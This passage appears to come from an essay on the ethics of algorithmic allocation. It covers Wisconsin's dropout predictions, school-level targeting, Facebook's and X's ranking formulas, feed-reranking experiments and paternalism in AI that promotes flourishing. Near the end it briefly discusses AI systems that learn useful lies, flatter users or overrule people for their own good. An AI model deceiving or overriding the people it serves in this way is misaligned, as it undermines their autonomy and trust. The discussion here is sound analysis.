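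Hospitals, schools and draft boards allocated burdens and scarce places long before they had software, often without a social welfare function. The political theorist Jon Elster studied the principles they used, which he called local justice. Das thinks designers of AI allocators should learn from these principles, and focuses on three that depend on how well off people are. An institution can help whoever is worst off now, whoever would be best off with help, or whoever would gain the most from it.

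Suppose a service has one place and three applicants.

| Applicant | Welfare without the place | Welfare with it | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 10 | 30 | Greatest need |
| Finn | 40 | 70 | Greatest gain |
| Gita | 80 | 90 | Best final state |

Maximizing the sum would give the place to Finn, while maximin and the Nash product would give it to Eva. Gita would not get it under any of these rules. Yet some elite public schools admit the pupils who will end up most accomplished, even if the school adds little to what they would have achieved anyway. Homeless services in most of the United States put the greatest need first, and battlefield medics treat the patients who will gain most.

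Even the greatest-gain principle may not maximise the total gain when there is more than one kind of help. Suppose a housing office has one flat and one rent subsidy. One family would gain 50 from the flat or 45 from the subsidy, and a second would gain 40 from the flat or 10 from the subsidy. If the office starts with the largest gain, the first family gets the flat, the second gets the subsidy, and the total is 60. Swapping the flat and the subsidy would raise the total to 85.

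These three principles still compare individuals. Elster's list also includes lotteries and waiting lists, which allocate resources without regard to welfare. A council might hold a lottery because residents regard one another as equals, a reason based on their relationship rather than on total welfare.

Das also points out that a series of decisions can each be locally just but together harm a particular group. A school, a clinic and a housing office could all follow defensible rules and all turn down people from the same neighbourhood. Working separately, each with its own data, they would not detect the pattern.

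Institutions have sometimes tried to consider an applicant's value to the community directly. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle decided which patients would get dialysis by judging their social worth, and it gave great weight to economic status. Das uses the case to warn against training AI on people's past judgements. The case also shows a risk of communal aims, because the committee could present its own prejudices as concern for society.

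### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 Wisconsin introduced an early-warning system that uses more than 40 facts about each pupil and their school to predict how likely the pupil is to finish high school on time. It labels the pupil's risk as low, moderate or high. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with records on about 215,000 pupils.

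The predictions ranked pupils by risk roughly correctly. About 97 percent of the low-risk group graduated on time, 83 percent of the moderate group and under 70 percent of the high-risk group. A prediction is useful only if somebody acts on it, so Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the high-risk label helped pupils graduate.

The study used a regression discontinuity design to estimate the label's effect, because pupils who had the label were more likely to drop out in any case and could not simply be compared with the rest. The system labels a pupil high risk if the top of its estimated range for that pupil's chance of graduating is below 78.5 percent. Pupils just below and just above that line are almost alike, so a sudden difference between their graduation rates is probably due to the label.

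Among 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff between the moderate-risk and high-risk labels, the high-risk label raised the on-time graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. If the estimate is right, the benefit is large, about equal to the gap in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th.

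This doesn't show that tutoring or counselling fails, because the label only alerts staff, and the state let schools decide how to respond. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to help pupils effectively after a warning. The comparison also provides little evidence about pupils far from the line, such as those with almost no chance of graduating.

The system also ranked some groups unfairly. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80 percent, white pupils got a score of about 0.35 and others about 0.6. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped white pupils before equally at-risk pupils of other races.

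Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything in the records and another only on facts about the pupil's surroundings, such as school size, average test scores and district income. They used each model to select the 11 percent of pupils with the highest predicted risk from a group of about 40,000 who were not in the training data. Of the pupils selected by the full model, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those selected by the model that used only their surroundings.

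They argue that this gap makes no difference to how much good the help does. If tutoring raises each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points, it adds 5 graduates per 100 pupils in either group. Only pupils whose chance is already above 95 percent would gain less, and neither model picked many of them. This assumes tutoring works equally well for both groups. The individual scores would be useful if tutoring helped the most troubled pupils more. If it helped pupils closer to graduating more, the school-based model would do better, because it picked pupils with higher attendance and test scores.

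Choosing by school overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10 percent of the pupils in the test had less than a 90 percent chance of graduating, according to the full model, but were not on the school-based list. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these pupils attend schools with more resources and fewer pupils in difficulty, so a counsellor is more likely to have time for them.

The school-based approach also lets a state provide help that it can't give to one pupil without giving it to classmates too, such as a smaller class or a better building. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10 percent of its dropouts, and Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts are "much more actionable". The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023 while it looked for tools better suited to schools'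 needs.

Perdomo and colleagues still judge both methods by the number of pupils who graduate. If the state closed one of the five schools and its pupils graduated at the same rate elsewhere, neither method would record a loss, even if the school had held its neighbourhood together.

### When is it better to help a whole school?

In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) turn the lesson from Wisconsin into a general model. An allocator can either pay for predictions about individuals and help the worst-off people, or use free statistics about units, such as schools, and help the worst-off units. Help raises a person's welfare by a fixed amount, up to a maximum, so people already doing well gain less. The allocator aims to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare.

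A hypothetical town has five schools with 100 pupils each, and half of all pupils are struggling. Tutoring helps a struggling pupil and does nothing for the rest. Predicting perfectly who is struggling costs as much as tutoring 30 pupils. The schools have 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 struggling pupils if the town is unequal, and 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40 if it is more equal.

| Budget | Struggling pupils reached by prediction | By whole schools, unequal town | By whole schools, equal town |
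|---|---|---|---|
| 100 places | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| 200 places | 170 | 160 | 115 |

With 100 places in the unequal town, the council does best by tutoring everyone in the worst school. In the other three cases, it does best by using prediction. A larger budget favours prediction because the fixed cost takes a smaller share of the money, and because without prediction the council would have to move on to schools with fewer struggling pupils.

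For schools spread evenly around the average, Shirali and colleagues show that choosing whole schools is certain to do at least as well as prediction when

p/B ≥ ρ × (1 − g × (1 − B/C))

p is the price of prediction, B is the budget and C is the cost of tutoring everyone. ρ is the average share of pupils doing well, and g measures how far schools differ from that average. In the unequal town, ρ is 0.5 and g is 0.8. With 100 places, the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.18, so the condition holds. With 200, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is about 0.26, so it fails.

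Teachers can improve on this without a predictive model, because they usually know which pupils need no help. Suppose each school leaves out its 30 most successful pupils. With 200 places in the unequal town, the council can tutor 70 struggling pupils in each of the two worst schools. If it shares the last 60 places at random among the remaining 70 pupils in the third school, it reaches about 43 more struggling pupils, for a total of 183, compared with 170 using prediction.

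Shirali and colleagues illustrate the model with census data on household income. Helping whole districts did better than prediction in eight school districts around Los Angeles and in a set of districts in New York state, where inequality was even higher. Prediction did better in Utah, where districts were more alike. These results depend on their assumption that prediction uses 20 percent of the budget. A state that already has the records and software might pay much less.

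*Who Pays the RENT?*, by contrast, finds that targeting high-risk properties prevents more evictions than visiting whole neighbourhoods. It studies where to send canvassers who go door to door telling tenants where to get help in and around St. Louis, one of the most segregated areas in the United States. In a simulation for St. Louis County, the budget was enough to visit every property in three neighbourhoods, and each visit cut the chance of an eviction by 30 percent. Visiting whole neighbourhoods prevented an expected 12 evictions, while visiting only high-risk properties prevented 67.

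The two results are compatible. Evictions are rare, so even in the worst neighbourhoods most visits are wasted. Over three months, about 25 percent of the county's high-risk properties had an eviction, compared with 0.5 percent of the others. The simulation also counted the resources canvassers used for travel but not those needed for the predictions, and it did not let canvassers skip households that were obviously secure, whereas teachers can skip successful pupils. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) makes the underlying point that inequality between units measures how much an allocator can learn about a person's welfare from that person's unit.

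If an allocator does choose units, it may not need precise data about them. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) finds that very rough estimates of how much each unit would benefit can still lead to nearly the best allocation. A small council could therefore rank its neighbourhoods without collecting detailed records on residents.

But a unit in these models is only a convenient way to find people. The 800 speakers of the town's minority language would be a useful unit if most of them were poor, but not if they were as well off as everyone else, and it would make no difference whether they still spoke the language.

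### Measuring the well-being of a community

To give a community's own condition some weight, an allocator needs a way to measure it. VanderWeele's *Measures of Community Well-Being* (2019) proposes a questionnaire that researchers can adapt to a family, workplace, city or nation. One of its six parts averages members' answers about how their own lives are going. In the other five, which have four items each, people judge the community as a whole.

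| Part | What the items ask |
|---|---|
| Good relationships | Does everyone have close relationships, respect, trust in the others, and a part in their well-being? |
| Proficient leadership | Do leaders care about everyone, do what is right, have the skills they need, and inspire people? |
| Healthy practices | Does the community have ways to bring people closer, settle conflicts fairly, sustain itself, and reach its goals? |
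| Satisfying community | Is everyone satisfied, does everyone think well of the community and feel they belong, and can people become more integrated? |
| Strong mission | Is the shared purpose clear, does the community improve the world, does it need everyone, and can it do more together than its members could separately? |

The eight items on practices and mission are the most clearly about the group. A fair way of settling conflicts belongs to the town as a whole, and the town's ability to sustain itself can't be divided into shares for each resident. The item on doing more together comes close to the idea of joint provision.

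The relationship items are partly about the group, because a list of how trusting each resident is would not show who trusts whom. The leadership items are about a few powerful individuals. Most of the satisfaction items are about all the members as individuals. If researchers knew how satisfied each resident was, they could work out whether everyone was satisfied without asking anything about the town.

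VanderWeele explains why people's ratings of their community can differ from the average of what they report about themselves. Suppose 80 of 100 residents rate their own sense of belonging 9 out of 10 and the other 20 rate it 2. The average is 7.6, but if everyone knows about the excluded minority, they may all give a low rating to the statement that each person has a sense of belonging. Those low ratings reveal a problem that the average hides, but so do the 100 individual answers. The example is therefore an argument against averaging, not for the idea that a community has a good beyond the good of its members.

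VanderWeele holds that community well-being is an end in itself as well as a means. The questionnaire can't show whether he is right, because a welfarist who valued fair ways of resolving conflicts only for their effects on residents could give the town the same ratings as someone who agreed with him.

Researchers first tested the questionnaire in and around Columbus, Ohio. *Reliability and Validity of a Multidimensional Measure of Subjective Community Well-Being* (Padgett, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 2,127 residents. The answers within each of the five parts were consistent, with Cronbach's alpha (maximum 1) ranging from 0.81 for mission to 0.93 for leadership.

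Padgett and colleagues recruited some residents online and others in person, mostly at libraries and community organisations. They expected the in-person group to be more active in the community, and treated a difference between the groups' scores as evidence that the questionnaire works. But both groups were rating the same city, Columbus. If active residents rate its practices differently, the score partly measures each person's relationship with the city. Active residents may also know more about it.

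VanderWeele acknowledges that a community's score can come only from averaging the answers of a sample of people. If a council told its allocator to maximise the score, it would be maximising average opinion, and the cheapest way to do that might be an advertising campaign praising the town's leaders. VanderWeele recommends combining the questionnaire with objective measures, some of which, such as infrastructure, exist only for a whole community. For the language, the council could record how many children speak it with their grandparents.

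The council would also have to decide whose community to measure. The hall might greatly improve the speakers' ratings of their own community but barely change how the 20,000 residents as a whole rate the town.

### Facebook's attempt at a communal aim

Facebook's feed is the best-known case of a feed with a communal aim and a bad measure of it. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The stated aim was to bring people closer together, which is a goal about relationships and not just each user's enjoyment of the feed.

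A program can't observe closeness, so Facebook counted interactions. According to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a substantial comment 30. Under that formula, a photo of a neighbour's new baby with 200 likes and 5 substantial comments would score 350. A false rumour that the council was about to close the language hall, with 20 likes and 40 substantial, furious comments, would score 1,220.

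Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were making their posts more sensational and angrier to suit the new ranking. The company later reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction and cut it to zero by late 2020. A spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and the timing gives his denial some support, since Americans were growing more hostile to the other party well before 2018. The documents are better evidence of how publishers responded than of how much the change harmed society.

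The mistake was to assume that more conversation meant better relationships. A comment seemed a better sign of friendship than a like because it took effort and involved another person, but quarrels produce long comments too. A closer measure might have been whether two people who argued under a post were still talking a month later, though publishers would no doubt have tried to exploit that too.

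### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people on both sides of a social divide approve of. Suppose two political camps have 100 users each. One post gets 90 likes from the first camp and 10 from the second, and another gets 45 from each. Ranking by total likes puts the divisive post first, by 100 to 90. One simple bridging rule applies the Nash product to camps instead of people. It multiplies the two camps' likes, which gives 900 for the divisive post and 2,025 for the other.

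The social network X uses a more sophisticated version in Community Notes. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. X shows a note to all users only if it wins approval from raters who usually disagree. In its basic form, the algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings and iᵤ is how generously the user rates. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is large when a user with a strong viewpoint rates a note that appeals to that viewpoint. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and the basic version shows a note when iₙ is at least 0.40.

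The algorithm starts with a table of ratings, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, without labels for which users are on the left or the right. It finds the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty is heavier for i's than for f's, so the algorithm attributes a rating to viewpoint when possible.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all users are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and fᵤ is +1 in one camp and −1 in the other. Two notes each have 100 ratings, 90 of them favourable.

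- For the first note, the 90 favourable ratings all come from one camp and the 10 unfavourable ones from the other. Ignoring the penalties, the numbers that fit are iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5, and X does not show the note.
- For the second note, each camp supplies 45 favourable and 5 unfavourable ratings. Viewpoint explains nothing, so fₙ is 0 and iₙ is 0.6, and X shows the note.

The two notes have the same average rating, so the score depends on who agrees with whom. The score can change when two people swap places, unlike the sum, minimum or product of welfare. Community Notes is therefore one of the few widely used allocators whose formula rewards a pattern among people. However, raters judge helpfulness, not welfare, and X can value agreement between opponents simply as evidence that a note is accurate.

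Bridging gives each side something like a veto, so an accurate note may never appear if one camp dislikes it. It also protects a group only when most of its members are in the same camp. If the town's main argument is about taxes, the algorithm will sort residents by their views on taxes, and the 800 speakers may be split between the two sides. A post mocking their language could then win approval from 90 percent of each camp and rank as a unifying message.

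### Experiments with people's feeds

Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no evidence that showing people less content from their own political side, or showing posts in chronological order, changed their political attitudes. Both changes affected all kinds of posts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tried a narrower change to find out whether hostile political posts make people colder towards supporters of the other party.

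Researchers ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2024 without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

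The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) describes a ten-day study that 1,256 people completed, with no changes to their feeds for the first three days. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for half the group. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts from the participant's own side. Everyone rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees, before and after.

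| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that the two-degree change, though small, equals about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The confidence intervals nearly reach zero, though, so the true effects could be much smaller. The changes in emotion had disappeared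 by the final survey, and the study did not follow people long enough to show whether the warmth lasted.

Showing people fewer hostile posts did not measurably reduce how often they visited X, liked posts or reshared them. A platform might therefore be able to make this change without losing much business, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss. The extension kept every post in the feed, so people could still see the hostile ones if they scrolled far enough. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team was careful about this because of concerns about censorship. But few people see a post that has been moved far down the feed, and some posts that express distrust of a political party may be justified warnings about it.

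A longer experiment altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, using content meant to bridge divides. It reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect, and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. They reported more bad experiences on social media, and the altered feeds had no detectable effect on their well-being or their empathy for the other side.

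If that result is right, it distinguishes a social aim from the usual welfarist one, because hostility fell a little but the participants' own lives did not measurably improve. A welfarist can answer that the benefits would go to other people, such as neighbours the participants no longer insult, or would come later through better government. Someone who thinks civic friendship is good in itself would count the fall in hostility as a gain even without those benefits.

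Neither experiment measured civic friendship, however. Their results are averages of how warmly each participant reported feeling towards the other party. An average rise of 2.11 degrees could mean that everyone became slightly warmer, or that a tenth of participants became 21 degrees warmer and nobody else changed. The second outcome might do more for a town if those people ran its clubs and newspapers, but it might do nothing if they never spoke to anyone from the other party.

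The participants in the ten-day study were also scattered across the United States, and the extension changed only their own feeds. If a platform changed the feeds of a whole town, people might also write different posts, reply to different neighbours and learn what others would tolerate. Those effects could be larger or smaller than the individual ones combined, and an experiment that treats people separately can't detect them.

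Researchers could instead change the feeds of everyone in some towns and nobody in others, then record how people interact, such as how often supporters of different parties reply to each other or join the same associations. Two towns could have the same average warmth of 40 degrees, one because rival supporters run the football club together and argue about it every week, and the other because rival supporters never meet.

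## When does promoting flourishing become paternalism?

The people in the ten-day study of X had installed the software that moved hostile posts down their feeds. Suppose X made the same change for every user without asking. If it did this to keep angry posts from making people harsher towards their neighbours, users might complain about censorship. If it did this to protect the readers themselves, users could also complain about paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices, without their consent, for their own good.

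An allocator that aims at flourishing is more open to the charge of paternalism than one that hands out cash. Flourishing means living well in a broad sense that includes health, relationships, meaning and character, and somebody has to decide what belongs on that list.

### What counts as paternalism?

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, has three conditions. A council acts paternalistically towards a resident if:

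1. it interferes with her liberty or autonomy
2. it does so without her consent
3. it does so only because it believes this will make her better off, or will promote her interests or values in some other way

A resident might spend her whole cash payment on lottery tickets. A soft paternalist would let the council delay the purchase only to find out whether she is acting voluntarily and knows the odds. A hard paternalist would sometimes let the council block it even if both are true. Paternalists also disagree about whether the council may interfere only with her means or also with her ends. A weak paternalist would let the council stop her if she is buying tickets to get out of debt, because the tickets will probably put her deeper in debt. A strong paternalist might also let the council stop her if she simply loves gambling, on the grounds that she is wrong to love it.

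Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes interfering with a person who is mistaken by her own standards, including those of her "true" or "ideal" self, from interfering with a person who is mistaken only by someone else's. An AI system that used a person's records to predict what she would want after careful thought could present almost any interference as a correction by her own standards. The prediction would be hard to check, because the only person who could confirm it currently disagrees with it.

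In his earlier essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in John Stuart Mill, one utilitarian and one based on the absolute value of free choice. The utilitarian argument supports only a presumption against interfering, which would weaken if a system could predict more accurately than the resident how a purchase would affect her life. The argument from free choice would not weaken, because it doesn't depend on her being a good judge. A welfarist can partly accommodate it by counting control over one's own life as part of welfare, so that overruling her reduces her welfare in one respect even when the forecast is right.

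### Does a collective good overrule people for their own sake?

If the council builds the language hall, 19,200 residents each lose 10 euros they would rather have kept. The council overrules them for the sake of the 800 speakers, not for their own good, so Dworkin's third condition for paternalism isn't met. It also isn't met for a resident who would happily risk a flood, because the council can't restore the river for everyone except her and overrules her to protect her neighbours. Most of the other residents want the protection but would like somebody else to pay for it, so making everyone contribute gets them something they want.

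Paternalism can still enter through the forecasts. Suppose the system credits each of the 19,200 with 3 euros' worth of benefit from living in a bilingual town, although they all say this is worth nothing to them. That adds 57,600 euros to the hall's total, more than the 40,000 euros by which it trailed the cash option. The hall then wins only because the system's estimate of what is good for the residents replaced their own. The council can test for this by removing the disputed benefit and checking whether the decision changes.

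The speakers may have a stronger complaint. The hall costs 250 euros per speaker and is worth 200 to each of them, so they would all rather have the money. The council is being paternalistic if it refuses because it thinks they would waste the cash and regret it. It might instead refuse because the language matters in itself. That reason isn't paternalistic, but the speakers may find it worse, because the council is then not trying to benefit them. The encyclopedia similarly distinguishes paternalism from legal moralism, the view that the law may ban conduct just because it is wrong or degrading, even if it harms nobody. So even if the council shows that it isn't being paternalistic, it still has to show that its policy is right.

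### Can the capability approach avoid paternalism?

*Perfectionism, Liberalism and Paternalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach* (Deneulin, 2002) argues that policies based on capabilities cannot avoid promoting a particular conception of the human good. For example, a council that allocated its budget using Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities would fund play and friendship whether or not residents had asked for them.

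Defenders reply that the council only provides options. It can open a swimming pool without making anybody swim. On this account, paternalism starts when a government promotes functionings (what people do) instead of capabilities (what they are able to do). Nussbaum treats such cases as exceptions.

Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, doubts that promoting functionings will stay exceptional. He uses Nussbaum's own statements to derive five categories of functionings that a capability theory more or less has to promote, and he argues that some of these categories tend to expand. For example, a child who never attends school will lack many capabilities as an adult, so the council has to make sure that children actually learn. But adults can also lose capabilities through disuse. Someone who never exercises may lose the ability to walk to the shops, so the argument for compulsory schooling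 could also support compulsory exercise.

There are ways to resist that step. Mill put the burden of proof on those who oppose paternalism towards children, and on those who favour it towards adults of sound mind. For Claassen, much depends on how high the minimum levels are, how many capabilities are on the list, and how far people are responsible for capabilities they lose through their own choices. If the council owes a heavy drinker a minimum level of health whatever he does, it always has a reason to interfere with his drinking. If it holds him responsible, it can leave him alone, but it may have to let his health fall below the minimum.

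Irreversible choices are hard for a different reason. Mill opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery, and the encyclopedia interprets this as limiting a person's freedom now to protect it later. That reasoning can justify preventing choices that destroy the ability to choose at all, but it can't extend to every choice that permanently closes an option, since having a child or giving up the violin at twelve does that too.

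The reply that capabilities are only options is weakest for a shared language. The pool is still there if nobody swims for a month, but a person can speak a language only if other people speak it too. To keep the language available to the next generation, the council has to get people to speak it now, perhaps by making children take lessons against their parents' wishes. Doing this for the children's sake is paternalistic towards them, and doing it for the other speakers' sake uses the children for somebody else's benefit. *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?* (Brune, 2018) argues more generally that capabilities can't be separated from functionings as cleanly as Nussbaum's defence needs.

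Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, thinks capability theorists emphasise options for fear of paternalism, but emphasise functionings for fear of fetishism, meaning valuing options without regard to what people get out of them. Carter concludes that the only account free of all paternalism is one on which freedom has value whatever the options are. An allocator that followed this account would usually prefer cash, because cash can buy almost anything. But it would also have to assign some value to another brand of washing liquid, and it would have no special reason to prioritise whether people can see a doctor.

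### London and Heidari's model

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use capabilities to separate helping people from several ways of wronging them. They start from Sen's capability set, with one addition:

Q = { f(x; s, c) : x in X, f in F }

As before, x is a bundle of resources and f is one way of using them. Here c describes the person, including her health and skills, and the new term s describes her society, including its roads and customs. Each result b is a combination of functionings.

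London and Heidari then judge Q from two points of view. Everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each basic capability, and Q* is the part of Q that meets every minimum. People also have their own goals, so v(b) scores an option separately on each goal the person holds after informed reflection. M is the Pareto frontier for those goals, the set of options for which no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another. They don't use a single overall score because they don't want to assume that people can trade every part of life against every other.

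Suppose Ines, a violinist on a low income, gets 200 euros a month in cash from the council. Her goals are health and music. The minimum for health is 4, and all her options meet the other minimums.

| Use of the money | Health | Music | Possible with food vouchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on food | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Half on food, half on lessons | 6 | 6 | No |
| Nearly all on lessons | 3 | 9 | No |

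With cash, Q contains all three options. Q* contains only the first two, because the third leaves her health below 4. M contains all three, because none beats another. The third option is therefore in M but not in Q*, and London and Heidari consider the model's ability to represent this kind of conflict a strength. They think society should make sure Ines is able to eat properly, but that it may go only so far in forcing her to, out of respect for her.

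Now the council replaces the cash with food vouchers. If a prime marks her situation afterwards, the change is permissible only if:

1. Q*′ is not empty, so she can still reach every minimum
2. for every b in M there is some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b), so each of her best plans survives or has a replacement at least as good on every goal

The vouchers pass the first test because she can still choose 8 for health and 2 for music. They fail the second because none of her remaining options gives her at least 6 for both. If the council also gave her free lessons that let her reach 8 and 9, the policy would pass both tests and help her, even though she no longer had the cash.

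The verdict depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose Ines had been getting nothing, and her only option was 3 for health and 2 for music. The same vouchers would then give her 8 for health and 2 for music, and would count as assistance. Dworkin's first condition raises the same problem. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a father who distrusts one child's judgement about money leaves the inheritance to another child, to spend in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is doubtful that the father has interfered with anybody's liberty. Whether vouchers are paternalistic therefore depends largely on whether Ines has a claim to the cash.

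That second starting point also shows a small fault in the mathematics. London and Heidari rightly say that the most important benefits lift people above a minimum they could not reach before. But their formula for improving Q* requires some option in the new Q* to be better than one in the old. Ines's old Q* was empty, so the formula misses her gain. In her case, the formula for life plans still captures it.

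### When overriding someone counts as help

London and Heidari allow some paternalism, using an example adapted from Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto a downtown train, and the other drags him off. This was justified because the friend met four conditions:

- she knew what he would choose if he were thinking clearly
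- he was unaware of a fact that would have changed his choice
- she had no time to tell him
- the burden on him was no greater than the risk of leaving him alone

She would have failed the last condition if she had injured him or stopped the whole train.

A council that gives Ines vouchers because it wants her to eat better fails at least two of these conditions. She already knows that food is good for her, and if she didn't, the council could tell her during the month between payments. This is unjustified paternalism, even if the council's motive is kind. London and Heidari's other categories depend on the means the council uses and whom it is trying to benefit.

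| What the council does | How the model classifies it |
|---|---|
| Offers vouchers worth 250 euros but lets her keep the cash if she prefers | Assistance |
| Holds a payment to a fraudster for an hour because nobody can reach her | Justified paternalism |
| Replaces cash with vouchers to improve her diet | Unjustified paternalism |
| Threatens to cut off her housing support unless she accepts vouchers | Coercion |
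| Hides from her that she could have had cash | Deception |
| Chooses vouchers because a supermarket pays it a commission | Exploitation |
| Uses its control of her income to make her do whatever it wants | Domination |

Domination is the broadest of these wrongs, and London and Heidari treat unjustified paternalism and exploitation as forms of it. It is also the main danger of pursuing a collective aim. If the council made Ines's payments depend on attending classes because it wanted more people to speak the minority language, it would be dominating her in London and Heidari's sense, by steering her life towards its own goal regardless of hers. This would not be paternalistic, because the council would not be acting for her good, and it would not be exploiting her for money.

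Ines could also ask for the vouchers herself because she knows she overspends. London and Heidari classify similar cases, such as software people install to stop themselves from sending messages when drunk, as justified paternalism. But giving Ines the vouchers wouldn't be paternalism under Dworkin's definition, because she would have consented.

A council might instead send vouchers by default and give cash to anyone who asks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call this a nudge, which changes how options are presented without removing any or making them much more costly. Ines's Q stays the same, so the default passes both of London and Heidari's tests. The default would stop being harmless if the system learned which residents never read their letters and used that to set it.

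The model is less useful for dividing a budget. It applies to one person at a time, and almost any cut to a person's existing support will make one of their best plans slightly worse. Read literally, the second test would give every current recipient something close to a veto over cuts. London and Heidari limit each person's claim by the basic entitlements of others, which would allow the council to move money from Ines's lessons to a neighbour's heating. It is much less clear that this limit would allow the council to move money to the hall.

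The model also depends on v, the goals people have on reflection, which nobody can observe directly. A system observes something closer to what London and Heidari call u, the passing preferences behind everyday choices. A system that dismissed every choice it rated poorly as u could justify a lot of paternalism. London and Heidari expect mistakes about people's values to be common, and they do not intend their model as a program for automatic compliance checks.

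### Should people choose the goals themselves?

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should actively support human and ecological flourishing as well as being safe. Its contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper compares AI safety researchers to twentieth-century psychologists, who learned a lot about mental illness before they studied what makes lives go well. A system can follow every safety rule and still flatter its users or waste their time.

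An AI system that promotes flourishing could push people towards a narrow set of values in the name of kindness. One proposed safeguard is to let users and communities decide what the system should pursue. This proposal distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help her act on her own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals for her. Users could choose a system that just follows instructions or one that holds them to their principles.

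Under consented guidance, Ines might tell the system to reserve half of each payment for food. If she changes her mind on the 20th, the system has to decide whether to obey her earlier instruction or her present one. London and Heidari's examples suggest keeping such restrictions short and narrow, so that a mistake does her little harm.

Consent works less well for a shared budget, because people can't opt out individually the way a user can switch off a chatbot's advice. If a council restores a river, all 20,000 residents get the same result. A vote for the restoration gives the decision some authority, but the residents who voted against it still haven't consented.

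Consent also doesn't make the chosen goals good. This is the main concern of the workshop paper "Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws" (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), which rejects aggregated human preferences as a target for AI. It cites an estimate that about 80 percent of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 percent of adults think physical punishment is necessary. A system that matched local preferences would endorse physical punishment wherever most people did.

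Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI to be competent, judged by results rather than users' approval, and require it to be factually accurate, honest and lawful. Within these requirements, AI could adapt to different values, for example by considering how much a culture relies on family in old age.

Kazeev and Phan also identify a "paternalism loophole" in their proposal. A system trained on results will learn that some lies are useful, since patients who overestimate a treatment are more likely to keep taking it. They therefore make honesty a constraint that no benefit can outweigh. Under this constraint, a system rewarded for residents' health could not falsely tell Ines that cash was unavailable, no matter how much better she would eat as a result. But it could take the cash away and tell her so, because the constraint forbids deceiving people for their own good but not openly overruling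 them.

The floor of four standards also gives too little protection in the example of child discipline. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so an AI there could advise a parent on using it to get obedience, and the advice could be honest, lawful and competent by the parent's own measure. Accuracy might require the AI to mention the harm to the child, but refusing would require a judgement about the child's interests, which none of the four standards includes. Kazeev and Phan keep separate safety limits on legal but harmful answers, but then those limits, rather than the four standards, protect the child, and somebody has to decide what they are.

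They also justify the floor in two different ways. They say it is what people aspire to when they reflect, and that it is based on facts outside anyone's preferences. The first justification does not fit a user who sincerely prefers comforting falsehoods, while the second makes his preference irrelevant. Still, refusing to flatter him is hardly paternalism, because it barely limits his liberty.

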